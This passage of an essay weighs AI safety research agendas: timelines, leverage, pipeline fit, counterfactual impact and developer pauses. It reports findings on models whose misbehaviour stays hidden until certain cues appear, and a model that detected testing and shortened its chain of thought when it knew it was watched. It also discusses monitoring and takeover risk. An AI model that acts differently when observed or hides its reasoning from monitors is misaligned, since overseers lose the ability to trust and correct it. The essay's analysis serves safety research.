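Another commenter, Haiku, objected that the AI would be misaligned, so nobody could trust its research. This is a serious problem for arguments and concepts that are difficult to check, but less so for formal proofs, which a computer can check. Researchers who expect to hand over an agenda to AI should therefore leave behind good tests of whether the agenda has succeeded.

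Jurkovic also recommended postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. For poorly fitting agendas, this would mean working on theory and small experiments first and writing the code for a full-scale training run later. AI may also help less with theory than with code. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists abilities that current systems haven't demonstrated, including choosing experiments and spotting important conceptual problems.

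### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

Some people would focus on short timelines even if they thought longer ones more likely. If time is short, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and the danger of AI taking control from humans will probably be greater, so each person's work may matter more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the expected effect of someone's work in a given scenario its leverage, and argues that this reasoning leaves out several advantages of having more time.

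With more time, resources for AI safety can grow. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the field, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. In Forethought's short scenario, AI research is fully automated by 2027, and in its medium scenario this happens by 2035. Growth at that rate over the eight years between them would multiply the community's resources by between two and six. People would also understand the problem better.

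Preventing a takeover is also more valuable if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two researchers at Forethought estimated the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power or society settling permanently on bad values. One put the value of the future about 30% higher in the medium scenario than in the short one, and the other put it about 50% higher. Both expected it to fall again by 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. They warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

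Suppose success is worth 1.4 times as much in the half of cases where there are at least six years. B's expected value rises to 1.05 and A's to 0.92, because A also benefits from some of those cases. But Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, because it expects them to reduce takeover risk more there. If A did 40% more good in the cases with less than six years, the two agendas would again be about equal.

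The advice differs for funders. Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people rather than money if time is short, and advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. An experienced engineer at an AI company might therefore reasonably choose A while a foundation pays for B.

The choice also depends on what other people are working on. Ord thinks that people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against AI arriving soon and probably underrate work that needs five years or more. But AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after they took AI timelines into account.

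### Fit does not predict effectiveness

A technique can be easy to adopt and still fail on a more capable model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation prompting and two other common remedies for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. All three could hide the problem instead of removing it, leaving a model that behaved well in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. The experiments used only small-scale fine-tuning, but developers use all three remedies in realistic pipelines.

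Results from midtraining are mixed. According to Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), Anthropic used midtraining to teach models their intended values, and misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar tasks fell from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in another. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found improvements under favourable conditions, but a small amount of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned. Frontier pipelines probably contain such conflicts, because different teams and outside suppliers contribute data. The stress tests mostly used one training run per condition and one fairly simple setting, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

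Monitoring fits existing pipelines very well, but the evidence it provides may become less reliable. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez says that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested. It also wrote a much shorter chain of thought when told that someone was reading it.

Some of the people closest to these methods doubt they will be enough. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks current methods can produce good behaviour in familiar conditions but don't guarantee it in new ones. Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, argued in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical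 backup in case today's methods fail completely.

Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research. They expect many of their plans to become unsuitable if a different kind of AI replaces the current one.

If A has only a 50% chance of working on the models that matter, its expected value falls from 0.76 to 0.38. But the same doubt applies to B. Its benefit of five is realistic only if interpretable architectures or gradient routing in pretraining work at frontier scale. Nobody has shown that they do, and the difficulty of adopting a method is not evidence that it is better.

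### Work that developers may do anyway

Choosing research by fit also favours techniques that developers have their own reasons to invent. Most of the quickly adopted techniques came from researchers at the companies that first used them. Huxiu reported that Anthropic described safety research as commercially valuable in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work in late 2026 and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

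An outside researcher should therefore count only the benefit that wouldn't have happened without them. Suppose a developer had a 70% chance of producing A at about the same time anyway, and a 10% chance of producing B. The outsider's added value would then fall to 0.23 for A and 0.68 for B. These percentages are invented too, but a gap like this would easily outweigh the effect of B's longer wait under most of the forecasts above.

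This consideration applies less to researchers inside the companies, since a technique may be something "developers would do anyway" only because those researchers do it. Getting a technique into use a few months earlier can also matter a lot if time is short. And an agenda may be neglected because experts have good reasons to think it won't work.

### Payoffs without adoption

B has only a 30% chance of adoption even if there is enough time, so much of its value may depend on what it achieves without being used in a frontier model. For example, bridges from sparse models might improve scientific understanding of ordinary models. Even a failed design such as SoLU can save other researchers from repeating the attempt.

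*Ways to buy time* describes two other ways research can influence decisions. Finding flaws in a proposed alignment method helps researchers decide what to work on next, and a convincing demonstration of danger might persuade a company not to deploy a model. Neither requires a method that could run in a commercial training pipeline.

Research can also provide evidence for safety standards. UA.News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a US law that would require government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test and audit frontier models, and let a regulator block the release of dangerous ones. Legislators are more likely to require something if someone has shown it can be done at a reasonable cost. The GRAM experiments, for instance, could support a rule that public models must lack certain dangerous knowledge, even if developers used another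 method to comply.

Standards may also specify when to stop. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd recommends agreeing on dangerous behaviours that would trigger a planned response, such as switching off a model or slowing AI development. Post-hoc interpretability or sparse research models might help people recognise these behaviours, even if the models studied never became products.

The last of these payoffs is having a method ready when a developer pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will last until at least January 2027, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), and Amodei said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. A delay just before pretraining is a good opportunity for gradient routing or a new architecture, because the developer has to begin a new run anyway.

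But six weeks is too short to develop either one from a small experiment, and Rodriguez argues that competition discourages companies from pausing voluntarily. Governments might impose a longer pause. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* is fairly pessimistic about this but notes that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

Preparation would therefore mean doing as much as possible in advance, including running larger tests, writing distributed training code and checking whether post-training undoes the method. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to use GRAM after a six-week delay would have to spend the delay finding out whether it works at a larger scale.
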